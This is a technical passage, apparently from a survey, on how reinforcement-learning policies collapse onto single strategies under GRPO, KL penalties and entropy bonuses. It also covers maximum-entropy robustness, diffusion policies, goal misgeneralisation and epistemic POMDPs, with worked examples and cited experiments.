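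Lochab and colleagues derive that the log-ratio of two correct strategies changes in expectation by ηA⁺K(pᵢ − pⱼ), where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct answer. They say the resulting collapse accelerates because the gap between the probabilities widens, but A⁺ shrinks as the model improves. If a share ρ of the answers is correct, A⁺ is about √((1 − ρ)/ρ), which goes to zero as ρ approaches 1. Dividing by the standard deviation still speeds up the narrowing. In the worked case with very large groups, the ratio of A to B would grow in proportion to t instead of √t. With groups of a fixed size, most groups eventually contain no wrong answers and produce no update, so the average growth falls back to √t.

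Drift and noise can also work together. Lochab and colleagues trained a small softmax policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the policy collapsed onto the most likely one within 300 updates in all five runs. When the three started equally likely, the policy still collapsed every time, onto one of them in three runs and onto each of the other two in one run. Chance in the early samples made one output more likely than the others, and the updates then amplified the difference.

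A strategy can become so rare that it almost never appears in the samples. If its probability is 0.001 and the group size is 16, it appears in only about 1.6% of groups. Lochab and colleagues call this stage irreversible, although strictly speaking the strategy could recover, because a softmax never assigns a probability of zero and training would reinforce a correct sample that used it. Such a sample may take a very long time to appear.

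Researchers disagree about whether GRPO has a systematic drift of this kind. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model GRPO with an equation that amounts to the natural gradient. In their model, the proportions among correct answers would stay fixed without noise, but sampling makes them shift randomly until one answer or a small group takes over. They simulated a policy with 12 possible answers, eight of them correct. With batches of 16 samples, one answer typically took over after about 4,700 updates. With batches of 64, none had taken over when the runs ended at 5,000 updates, so the simulation doesn't show how much longer the mixture would have lasted.

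The two accounts disagree because they use different gradients. Neither equation applies exactly to a large language model, because all the model's answers depend on the same network weights, so an update to one answer changes the others. But both accounts predict that the model will lose variety among its correct answers, and researchers have measured falling entropy in many models trained this way.

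### Committing too early

The same self-reinforcement can make an agent settle on a strategy when a better one is available. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a two-armed slot machine in which one arm pays 1 and the other 0. The agent learned by the sampled natural gradient, which adds η(r − b)/pᵢ to the score of the arm just pulled, where η is the step size, r is the reward, b is the baseline and pᵢ is the agent's probability of pulling that arm.

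With the baseline b set to −1, subtracting it from a reward of 0 leaves +1, so even the worthless arm becomes more likely each time the agent pulls it. After 200 steps, the agent was stuck on that arm in 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs, with larger step sizes giving higher percentages. Once an agent has pulled the wrong arm a few times in a row, the probability of that arm can approach 1 so quickly that the agent never pulls the other arm again.

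Textbooks usually justify baselines by saying that they reduce the variance of updates, which should speed up learning. Chung and colleagues tested this with three arms paying 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines that produce exactly equal variance, one ½ above the variance-minimising baseline and one ½ below it. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but with the lower one the agent quickly became nearly deterministic, and in some runs it settled on the arm paying 0.7. A low baseline makes most results count as successes, so the agent repeats whatever it has just done, whereas a high one makes mediocre results count as failures, so the agent tries other arms. Chung and colleagues also prove that, for some three-armed machine, the minimum-variance baseline can leave the agent on a worse arm permanently, while a noisier baseline leads to the best arm with certainty.

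*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this explanation. The sampled natural gradient converges to the best policy when the baseline is the policy's average reward, even though the variance of its updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive.

For the same reason, the natural gradient's neat treatment of ties is less useful than it looks. Mei and colleagues prove that, with sampling and no baseline, it can settle permanently on any action, including the worst. The ordinary gradient is slower when the gradients are exact, but it still approaches the best policy when it relies on samples. More generally, a method that learns only from its own samples, with no outside information about which action is best, can be certain of reaching the best policy only if it converges no faster than 1/t.

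These theorems assume a single best action and rewards without noise. When two strategies are equally good, there is even less to stop an agent from committing to one early, because no difference in reward would move it back towards the other.

### When an agent stops collecting evidence

Chung and colleagues trace the problem to the data. An agent that learns only from its current behaviour gets most of its evidence about the actions it already prefers. A bad update leads to worse data, which leads to further bad updates. They prove that, in their setting, sampling every action with a large enough probability at every step breaks this loop and lets the agent approach the best policy.

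*Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) reports the same loop in Q-learning, which relies on estimated values rather than softmax scores. The agents used a machine with two arms. The right arm's reward averaged 1, but with a standard deviation of 2.5, so it was often negative. The left arm's reward was always 0. All 100 agents began with accurate estimates of the average rewards and pulled the right arm, but all eventually switched to the left.

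A run of low payments from the right arm can push its estimated value below the left arm's. The agent then pulls the left arm and learns nothing more about the right one, so the estimate stays too low. The left arm always pays the same amount, so no run of low payments sends the agent back. Vivanti and colleagues call this the "Boring Areas Trap". When they added noise with an average of zero to the left arm's payments, most agents ended up on the right arm.

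The setup makes the trap easy to fall into. The noise is large compared with the difference between the arms, the agents explored at random less over time, and Vivanti and colleagues acknowledge that a very small learning rate would make the switch rare. Still, the agents preferred an option for a reason unrelated to its average reward. If both arms had had the same average reward, the same process would have favoured the steadier one.

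In tasks with many steps, an agent that neglects a strategy also stops getting better at it. Suppose routes A and B are equally long, and each crosses a stream on stepping stones that the agent has to learn to cross by practice. If the agent happens to take A more often early on, it will soon cross there without slipping but still fall in on B. Route B is now slower for this agent and earns a lower return, so even an exact gradient would favour A.

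## What entropy bonuses and KL penalties preserve

The usual way to keep a policy from narrowing is to add a second term to its objective, either an entropy bonus or a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model. Either term makes the optimal distribution unique, even when several strategies earn the same reward, and a short formula gives that distribution.

### The best distribution under a penalty

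Treat each complete outcome y, such as a route or an answer, as a single choice. Let R(y) be its reward and π₀(y) its probability under the reference model. Training then maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the temperature β is the weight on the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ln π(y) − ln(π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))].

The products π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a distribution,

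π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats this kind of training as an attempt to match a target distribution. If the target has little variety, a better training algorithm won't help.

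An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so its target is proportional to exp(R(y)/β). Some methods use both, with weight β on the divergence and η on the entropy, and for these GX-Chen and colleagues derive a target proportional to π₀(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(R(y)/(β+η)). The entropy bonus flattens the reference, and both weights weaken the effect of the reward.

An agent with an entropy bonus and β = 1 makes a single choice, at the forest fork. Route A is 10 steps long and route B is 11, so under the target policy the agent takes A about 2.7 times as often as B, or on 73% of trips, and the average trip is 10.27 steps.

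When the agent makes a choice at every step, the bonus spreads probability over paths, and an engineer may not count each path as a separate strategy. In a deterministic environment without discounting, the entropies of the individual choices add up to the entropy of the whole path, and the target gives all equally rewarded paths the same probability. In the grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, 35 paths lead to one destination and 7 to the other, so the bonus alone would send the agent to the first destination five times as often as to the second.

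### Small differences in reward

The sum Z cancels when one compares two outcomes:

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp[(R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β].

The ratio between two answers' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference and earn 1.0 and 0.9. The middle column below shows how many times more likely the better answer is under the target. The last column shows the same ratio when the penalty is KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the other order. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target is then βπ₀(y) / (Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

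| β | Ratio with KL(π ‖ π₀) | Ratio with KL(π₀ ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | more than 10⁴³ | 200 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. With the standard penalty, a policy that matched its target at that setting would never produce the second answer in practice, though it is nearly as good as the first. The forest agent reaches the same point sooner because its routes differ by a whole step. At β = 0.1 its target takes route B about once in 22,000 trips. (These values of β mean something only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.)

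GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the order of the divergence affects variety less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities do. The table partly supports this, since both ratios grow as β shrinks. But when β is small and rewards are unequal, the order makes a large practical difference, because an answer 200 times rarer than another still turns up in a few hundred samples.

### Equal rewards

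If two outcomes earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the target as in the reference, whatever the value of β. The ratio is the same under both forward and reverse KL.

Suppose a language model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by a rare one 0.3% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. When β is small, the target contains almost no wrong answers, and it uses the common method 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. The rare method's probability has more than tripled, but it is still 100 times less likely than the common one. Lowering β further can't change that ratio. To make the two methods equally likely, an engineer has to change the reward, and GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to do this.

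When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which outcome the policy favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, an outcome with a reward of 0.75 had a reference probability of about 1.7%, and one with a reward of 1.0 had about 0.26%. The formula makes them equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained policy favoured the 0.75 outcome at β = 0.15 and the 1.0 outcome at β = 0.10.

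The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits when rewards are unequal and β is small, but it fits less well when rewards are equal, because the target then keeps whatever balance the reference had. For example, if the reference takes two equally good routes equally often, the target does too.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows that training can leave a language model narrower than its target. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty produced a model that gave only one of the two answers. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, and the rest settled on 2. The target keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the penalty should have preserved both answers unless the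 original model hardly ever said 2. Even in that case, no target of this form could produce the runs that settled on 2.

The drift and sampling noise described in the last section could explain these runs, because a small penalty holds the policy in place only weakly. Suppose A and B are the only options left, they earn the same reward, and training follows the exact ordinary gradient. Write ℓ for ln(p_A/p_B) and ℓ₀ for its value in the reference. Then

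dℓ/dt = −2β p_A p_B (ℓ − ℓ₀).

The penalty pulls the ratio back, but slowly. If A has reached a probability of 0.9 and β is 0.001, the penalty closes less than 0.02% of the gap per unit of training time, and noise can easily outweigh that. Sinha and colleagues say the penalty only opposes a pressure to collapse, so engineers must tune it carefully. When rewards are equal, that is a fair description of training but not of the optimum, which has the same ratio at every positive β.

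### Right-or-wrong rewards

Rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one are standard when training language models on mathematics. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what the penalty does in this case. Without it, all distributions over correct answers tie. With it, the target approaches a particular one of these distributions as β goes to zero, namely the reference model restricted to correct answers:

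p\*(y) = π₀(y) / A₁ if y is correct, and 0 otherwise,

where A₁ is the share of the reference model's answers that are correct. Dymetman calls p\* the filtered model. Of all distributions that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

The share μ of correct answers in the target satisfies

μ / (1 − μ) = [A₁ / (1 − A₁)] · exp(1/β).

The target is right 90% of the time at β ≈ 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and at β ≈ 0.45 if the reference is right half the time. In the second case, the target is already right on more than 99.99% of attempts at β = 0.1. Lowering β further barely changes the target, so an unrestricted model would lose no variety among its correct answers.

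However, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To match the filtered model, it would have to adjust each token's probability by the chance that the answer ends up correct if it continues with that token. This is much harder than memorising a single correct answer, and Dymetman cites results showing that for some checkers no such model can do it.

If the filtered model is out of reach, the objective has to rank the policies that remain. The difference in score between two of them is

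J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β [KL(π′ ‖ π₀) − KL(π ‖ π₀)].

As β shrinks, the second part matters less, until the score depends only on the share of correct answers. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is correct 93% of the time and gives the three correct answers in the same proportions as the filtered model. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer on 88% of attempts. Their divergences from the reference are about 0.44 and 1.22 respectively, so the narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064.

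His main experiment is small enough to compute exactly, without sampling. A model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference model's third token depends on both earlier tokens, but the trained model's depends only on the second, so the trained model can't directly match its last token to its first. Training started from the reference, which was right about 35% of the time.

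| β | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over many others |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that aren't 000, 111 or 222, and the trained model drops all six. Dymetman found the same pattern with eight randomly generated reference models. Models of the same restricted kind can stay much closer to the filtered model, but are then wrong more often. The one from which the filtered model diverges least is correct only about 39% of the time.

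The restriction explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. If the restricted model is always correct, it can use at most three sequences, because each middle token has to determine the last one. But a mixture of 000, 111 and 222 in the reference's proportions is also always correct, and the restricted model can get arbitrarily close to it. This mixture diverges less from the reference than 000 alone does, so it scores higher at every β. The fall from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took.

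Another of Dymetman's tests supports this reading. He trained a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed at small β. Starting it from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. He suggests that the steep early gain from becoming correct drives the policy onto a few answers before it can spread out. He offers the whole account to explain why language models trained this way often lose pass@k at large k. The toy model shows that the mechanism exists, but we don't yet know how much of the loss in large models it explains.

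### Proofs that regularisation prevents collapse

Some papers appear to prove that entropy bonuses and KL penalties do prevent collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one language model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus on both. They prove in an appendix that the first model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

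The proof uses the same formula for the optimum. If the reference gives every action a positive probability, then π₀(a) exp(V(a)/β), where V(a) is the value of action a, is positive, so the target also gives every action a positive probability. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, an answer that earns 0.1 less than another has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With 16 samples per question, it would appear for roughly one question in 1,400. At β = 0.001, it would effectively never appear.

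A softmax policy gives every action a positive probability even without a penalty. This was true even of the policies in the last section that had settled on one option. The theorem therefore rules out zero probabilities, which a softmax policy can't have anyway. It also describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-value actions as the weight on the penalty goes to zero.

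### Entropy and the worst case

The best theoretical argument for entropy bonuses concerns changes to the environment. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies maximum-entropy training, which adds an entropy bonus at every step. It measures a policy by its return in the worst environment an adversary can choose from a given set.

They first prove that the maximum-entropy objective equals the worst-case return over a set of reward functions, none of which is much lower than the original. With an entropy weight of 1, the worst function in the set is r(s, a) − ln π(a | s), which gives an action less reward the more often the agent takes it. An agent that puts all its probability on one action is not protected by the other actions available to it.

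The second result, about changes to the transition rule, is closer to the fallen tree. Let p be the rule in training and p̃ the rule after the disturbance. For an episode that passes through the states s₁, …, s_T, they define

d = Σₜ ln Σₐ,ₛ′ [p(s′ | sₜ, a) / p̃(s′ | sₜ, a)],

with integrals in place of the inner sum if states and actions are continuous. The disturbance set contains every rule p̃ for which d, averaged over the agent's episodes in training, is at most some budget ε. The adversary can spend the budget on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With finitely many actions, ε is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, so a policy with more entropy has a larger set.

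The guarantee requires positive rewards and an agent that trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one its designer cares about:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r(s, a) + H[s′ | s, a].

The last term is the entropy of the next state, which one can ignore if the environment is equally random everywhere. Let J̄ be the maximum-entropy objective computed with r̄ in the training environment. Then the worst-case return is at least T exp(J̄) over the disturbances in the set combined with limited changes to the reward. Maximising J̄ raises this lower bound, though the true worst case may lie well above it. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

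The fallen tree is outside this set. In training, a step forward from the square in front of it always succeeds, and after the tree falls it never does. So p̃ is 0 where p is 1, d is infinite for any episode that reaches the square, and no finite budget allows this disturbance. The theorem covers disturbances that make familiar transitions less likely but not ones that make them impossible. The set also depends on the policy, so two policies have guarantees against different disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine give a smaller set that doesn't depend on the policy. In a system with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, this set includes limited shifts in where each action takes the agent.

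Their experiments go further than the theorem. They compared soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy method, with TD3, a standard method that learns a deterministic policy. In one task, a simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal. After training, they placed an obstacle in the way. The TD3 policy always pushed the puck along the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The soft actor-critic policy used many routes, some of which still worked. In another test, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the soft actor-critic policy still succeeded that often, and beyond 2 cm neither did.

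Policies trained with different weights on entropy did equally well when the puck was left undisturbed, but when the experimenters displaced it 20 steps into an episode, only the policy trained with the largest weight coped with bigger displacements. In tests that changed the masses of simulated robots, maximum-entropy training with a large weight also did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness.

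In another task, an agent crossed a plane with costly regions near the start, and an L-shaped obstacle appeared later on its route. The maximum-entropy policy acted almost deterministically near the costly regions and more randomly after them, and it often got around the obstacle. Adding random noise to the standard policy's actions could also get it past the obstacle, but only if it strayed into the costly regions first. Adding noise uniformly therefore works less well than learning where random variation is safe.

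Some of the robustness comes from keeping a margin for error rather than from having several routes. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained agents at different temperatures on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and Hopper, then tested them under external noise, with each agent always taking its policy's most likely action. Agents trained at higher temperatures earned less reward but broke the safety constraints less often, because they had learned to avoid valuable states in which many of the available actions lead to failure. An agent that acts randomly during training would often fail in those states.

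More entropy isn't always better. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested policies for controlling two simulated physical systems when their observations were noisy. In one, the Lorenz system, robustness kept improving as the entropy weight increased, but in the other it peaked at an intermediate weight. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, found that an entropy bonus can make training fail on control tasks that need precise actions, including some that methods without the bonus can learn.

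### One peak or several

For a robot, an action is usually a list of continuous numbers, such as the torque on each joint, and the policy is a probability distribution over these lists. Soft actor-critic normally uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean and spread depend on the state. It trains this Gaussian to approximate a target distribution proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where Q is the estimated value of an action, including later entropy bonuses. A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't match the target in states where the target has several.

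Suppose a robot must steer round a pole, and the target distribution has two equal, narrow peaks at −1 (left) and +1 (right), each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Training minimises KL(π ‖ target), which heavily penalises the policy π for putting probability where the target has almost none. A Gaussian policy that matches one peak has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. One centred between the peaks and wide enough to cover both has a divergence of at least 16, because it often steers into the pole. So the Gaussian settles on one side, and the entropy bonus can only add a little noise around that one strategy.

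The Gaussian robot has the same difficulty as Dymetman's three-token model. Its policy is too simple to fit the target, so the best policy it can attain is narrower than the target. A policy flexible enough to have both peaks would use both and bring the divergence to zero. People often attribute the narrowing to the order of the arguments in the divergence and call KL(π ‖ target) "mode seeking", but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this description applies only to policies with this limitation.

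Soft actor-critic still learned many routes in the puck experiment because the agent chooses again at every step. A slightly random early push can send the puck a little to the left or right, and later actions depend on where the puck is, so choices drawn from single-peaked distributions can produce several routes. This works when routes separate gradually, but not when the agent must commit at once to one of two very different actions.

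Diffusion policies remove the restriction because they can represent distributions with many peaks. A diffusion model starts from random noise and uses a neural network to predict what to remove at each of several steps. Such models normally learn from samples of the distribution they are to imitate, but here only estimates of each action's value, Q, are available. Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy*, solve this by drawing many candidate actions around a noisy one and weighting each by exp(Q/β). They then train the network to predict the weighted average of the noise that separates the candidates from the noisy action.

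In their simplest test, a point on a plane had to reach any one of four symmetrically placed goals. The trained policy went to all four. An earlier paper, *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reported a similar four-goal comparison. A diffusion policy reproduced the several peaks, but soft actor-critic, TD3 and PPO (a common policy-gradient method) did not.

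Diffusion policies also do well on standard benchmarks. On six simulated robot tasks, Dong and colleagues' method beat soft actor-critic, TD3 and another maximum-entropy method on four and matched them on the other two. *DIME* (2025), which also combines diffusion with maximum-entropy training, beat leading Gaussian methods on 10 of 13 control tasks.

These scores are evidence that variety helps an agent find a good strategy, but they provide little evidence about whether the agent keeps using the others. During evaluation, Dong and colleagues sample several actions from the trained policy and carry out only the one with the highest estimated value, because deterministic policies usually score better in tests. They don't report what happens when something blocks the way to a goal. An agent that selects actions this way would have to lower its estimate for the blocked route before it tried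 another.

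## When a narrow strategy is brittle

Settling on one strategy doesn't by itself make an agent brittle. Blaming a failure on narrowness takes an argument with four premises:

1. Training left the agent with a single strategy.
2. The environment shift defeats that strategy.
3. Another available strategy would still have worked.
4. The agent can't reach that other strategy in time.

### Where the argument can break

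An agent's behaviour in training isn't enough to show that it has only one strategy. It may have a plan for when A is closed, which it never uses while A is open. An agent can also keep using an alternative at a low rate. In the worked case with the swamp, the agent still took B on nearly one trip in ten after it had learned to succeed 99.9% of the time.

To show that an agent was too narrow, an experimenter has to compare it with an agent that copes with the same shift. A fall in the agent's score isn't enough, because the score can fall even when knowing another strategy wouldn't help. If mud adds half a step to route A, the trip takes 10.5 steps but A is still the better route, so an agent that has forgotten B loses nothing. If a storm blocks both routes, remembering B wouldn't help either.

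Whether an agent can change in time depends on how it adapts. Suppose it goes on training after the tree falls, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and let p be its probability of taking B. The ordinary policy gradient then gives

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²,

so recovery is very slow when p is small. With training time measured as in the swamp case, reaching p = ½ takes about 7 units from a start of 0.1, about 500 from 0.001 and about 500,000 from one in a million. The exact natural gradient would need only 14 units even from one in a million. But an agent that learns from its own trips has to take B once before it can reinforce it, and at that probability the first such trip comes after a million attempts on average.

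Some failures leave the agent no second attempt. Having other strategies to fall back on helps only if the agent survives its first failure, and a plan that changes with what the agent observes helps only if some warning comes before the loss.

### Misread inputs and wrong goals

Other failures resemble this kind of brittleness but have different causes. Suppose low winter sun casts a shadow across the path, and the agent's vision network mistakes the shadow for the fork, so the agent turns into the bushes. Knowing route B wouldn't help, because the agent would turn too early on that route as well.

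An agent can also learn to navigate its environment well and still pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this with CoinRun, a video game from the Procgen benchmark in which the player gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The levels are randomly generated, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end and was the only source of reward. When the coin was placed at random in test levels, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

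Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Learning ten ways to reach the end of the level would not fix the problem. Switching strategy when something goes wrong would not help either, because the agent reaches the place it was aiming for and so detects no failure.

The cause is nevertheless related to the one in the forest. In every training level, going to the coin and to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't select between them, just as it can't select between always taking A and the contingent plan while A is open. The remedy is also related. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

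### An agent that repeats its wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues explain how training on a limited set of environments produces an agent that can't recover from its mistakes. They imagine a robot that has to find and feed the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map, which always shows the right place. With a limited number of training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the best policy in training is to rely on the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

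They turned the same idea into an experiment with pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees one picture and guesses its category. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and guesses again, up to 20 times. A correct guess ends the episode. They trained a DQN agent, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, on 10,000 pictures. To rule out poor exploration as an explanation, they filled its memory beforehand with every possible guess for every training picture.

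On new pictures, the DQN agent either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two variants. One kept the agent's first guess and, if that was wrong, guessed at random afterwards. The other tried each category once, from most to least likely according to a trained classifier. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but both variants did better than the DQN agent on new ones.

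The random variant is the cleaner comparison because it misreads the same pictures on the first guess. The DQN agent loses 20 points on each picture it misreads. Guessing at random after the first mistake reduces the average loss to about 9 points, so more than half of the DQN agent's loss comes from repeating the same wrong guess. Going through the categories in order loses at most 9 points. The first error is a failure to generalise, which no repertoire would have prevented, but the other 19 fit the four premises. The agent had nine other guesses available, one of which was right, but no way to switch to them.

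### The epistemic POMDP

A picture fully determines its category, so the task is an ordinary MDP, and an agent that had learned the right category for every picture would never need a second guess. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent with limited training is like one that can't observe the whole state, because everything it met in training fits several possible environments and doesn't show which one it is in.

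They call the resulting task an epistemic POMDP. (A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, in which part of the state is hidden from the agent.) Write P(M | D) for the probability of environment M given the training experience D. Each episode draws one environment from this distribution and keeps it fixed. The agent observes the ordinary state but not which environment it is in. A policy's expected return at test time is then

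J(π) = E over M ~ P(M | D) of [J_M(π)],

where J_M(π) is its return in environment M. This holds if the distribution correctly describes the agent's uncertainty.

In the guessing task, the best policy for this objective is to guess the categories in order, from most to least probable. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best to guess at random, choosing each category with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is right. Suppose a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1. The square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so this agent should guess "shirt" 75% of the time.

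| Policy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guesses "shirt" | 2 |
| Tosses a fair coin each time | 1 |
| Guesses "shirt" 75% of the time | 0.6 |
| Guesses "shirt", then "coat" | 0.1 |

Random guessing gets most of the way from the first row to the last, but memory again does better than randomness.

Ghosh and colleagues prove several results that limit what one can expect of simpler remedies. A strategy can be the best one in 99% of the possible environments and still be a bad choice. If it earns 1 point per step in those environments and loses 199 points per step in the rest, it loses 1 point per step on average, and doing nothing would be better.

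Another of their examples matters for repertoires. Two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, a different action does the reverse, and waiting earns 0 in both. An agent without memory should always wait, although waiting is never the best action in either environment. Looking through the windows of the zoo is the same sort of strategy. A designer who built a repertoire by collecting the best policy for each training environment would leave both of them out. (With memory, the agent should try one of the risky actions. The first step costs half a point on average, but it reveals which action earns 1 from then on.)

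They also show that adding randomness everywhere can fail. Suppose an agent moves through a tree of left and right turns, ten turns deep, with the goal equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. After each miss, it starts again from the top. An agent with no memory of earlier attempts should choose at random at the first turn and then keep going in the same direction, which reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If it also has a 10% chance of going the wrong way at each later turn, it reaches the goal on only 19% of attempts. Randomness helps only at the first turn, where the agent is uncertain, but an entropy bonus applied evenly encourages it at every turn. For one family of tasks in which the agent has to find an unknown goal, however, Ghosh and colleagues show that maximum-entropy training gives exactly the best memoryless policy.

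### Training as if the environment were known

An agent that solves the epistemic POMDP still maximises expected reward. This is a good reason to attribute brittleness to training the agent as if it already knew its environment, rather than to reward maximisation. If training reflected the agent's uncertainty about its environment, maximising reward would produce plans that depend on what the agent observes.

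The forest example supports this. If a tree lies across route A on a fraction q of training trips, the contingent plan averages 10 + 9q steps, which is fewer than the 11 steps of always taking B as long as q is below 1/9. Always taking A averages 10 + 90q steps.

| Share of trips with A blocked (q) | Always A | Always B | Contingent plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 11 | 10.09 |
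| 5% | 14.5 | 11 | 10.45 |
| 1 in 9 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 20% | 28 | 11 | 11.8 |

For any q between 0 and 1/9, a reward-maximising agent therefore has a reason to learn the contingent plan. At q = 0 the reward does not favour the plan, and just above zero it favours it only weakly. The plan's advantage over always taking A is 81q steps per trip. If the tree is there one time in a thousand, that is 0.08 steps per trip, and the agent would meet the tree only about ten times in 10,000 training trips.

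The limit of 1/9 assumes that the agent discovers the tree after 4 steps. If it discovers the tree after k steps, the plan takes 10 + (2k + 1)q steps on average and is better than always taking B as long as q is below 1/(2k + 1). If the agent can see the tree from the fork, k is 0 and the plan is better as long as A is sometimes open. If it discovers the tree only after 9 steps, the limit drops to 1/19.

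Memory, by contrast, raises the limit considerably. Suppose that the tree, if it falls, stays for N trips, and that the agent remembers it. Trying A first then takes 10N + (N + 8)q steps on average, compared with 11N for always taking B, so it is better if q is below N/(N + 8). For ten trips the limit is 5/9. An agent with ten trips ahead of it should therefore try A first even if A is slightly more likely than not to be blocked, because finding it open saves a step on every later trip.

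So the reply is correct, but like a richer reward, it depends on somebody foreseeing what might go wrong. If nobody thinks of fallen trees, q is 0 in training. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, because it holds only if the distribution allows for the true environment.

### LEEP and what came after it

Computing the exact distribution over environments is infeasible for anything as complicated as a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP ("linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP"). It trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. A KL penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Where all four policies give the same probabilities, the combined policy does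 too. If two always go left and two always go right, it goes each way half the time. The combined policy therefore acts randomly mainly where different samples of the training levels lead to different actions.

When trained on 200 levels and tested on new ones, LEEP scored higher than PPO with an entropy bonus on three of four Procgen games (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and about the same on the fourth, BigFish. With only 50 Maze training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of an untrained random policy, but LEEP's did not. Four policies without LEEP's penalty also improved on PPO, but by less than LEEP did.

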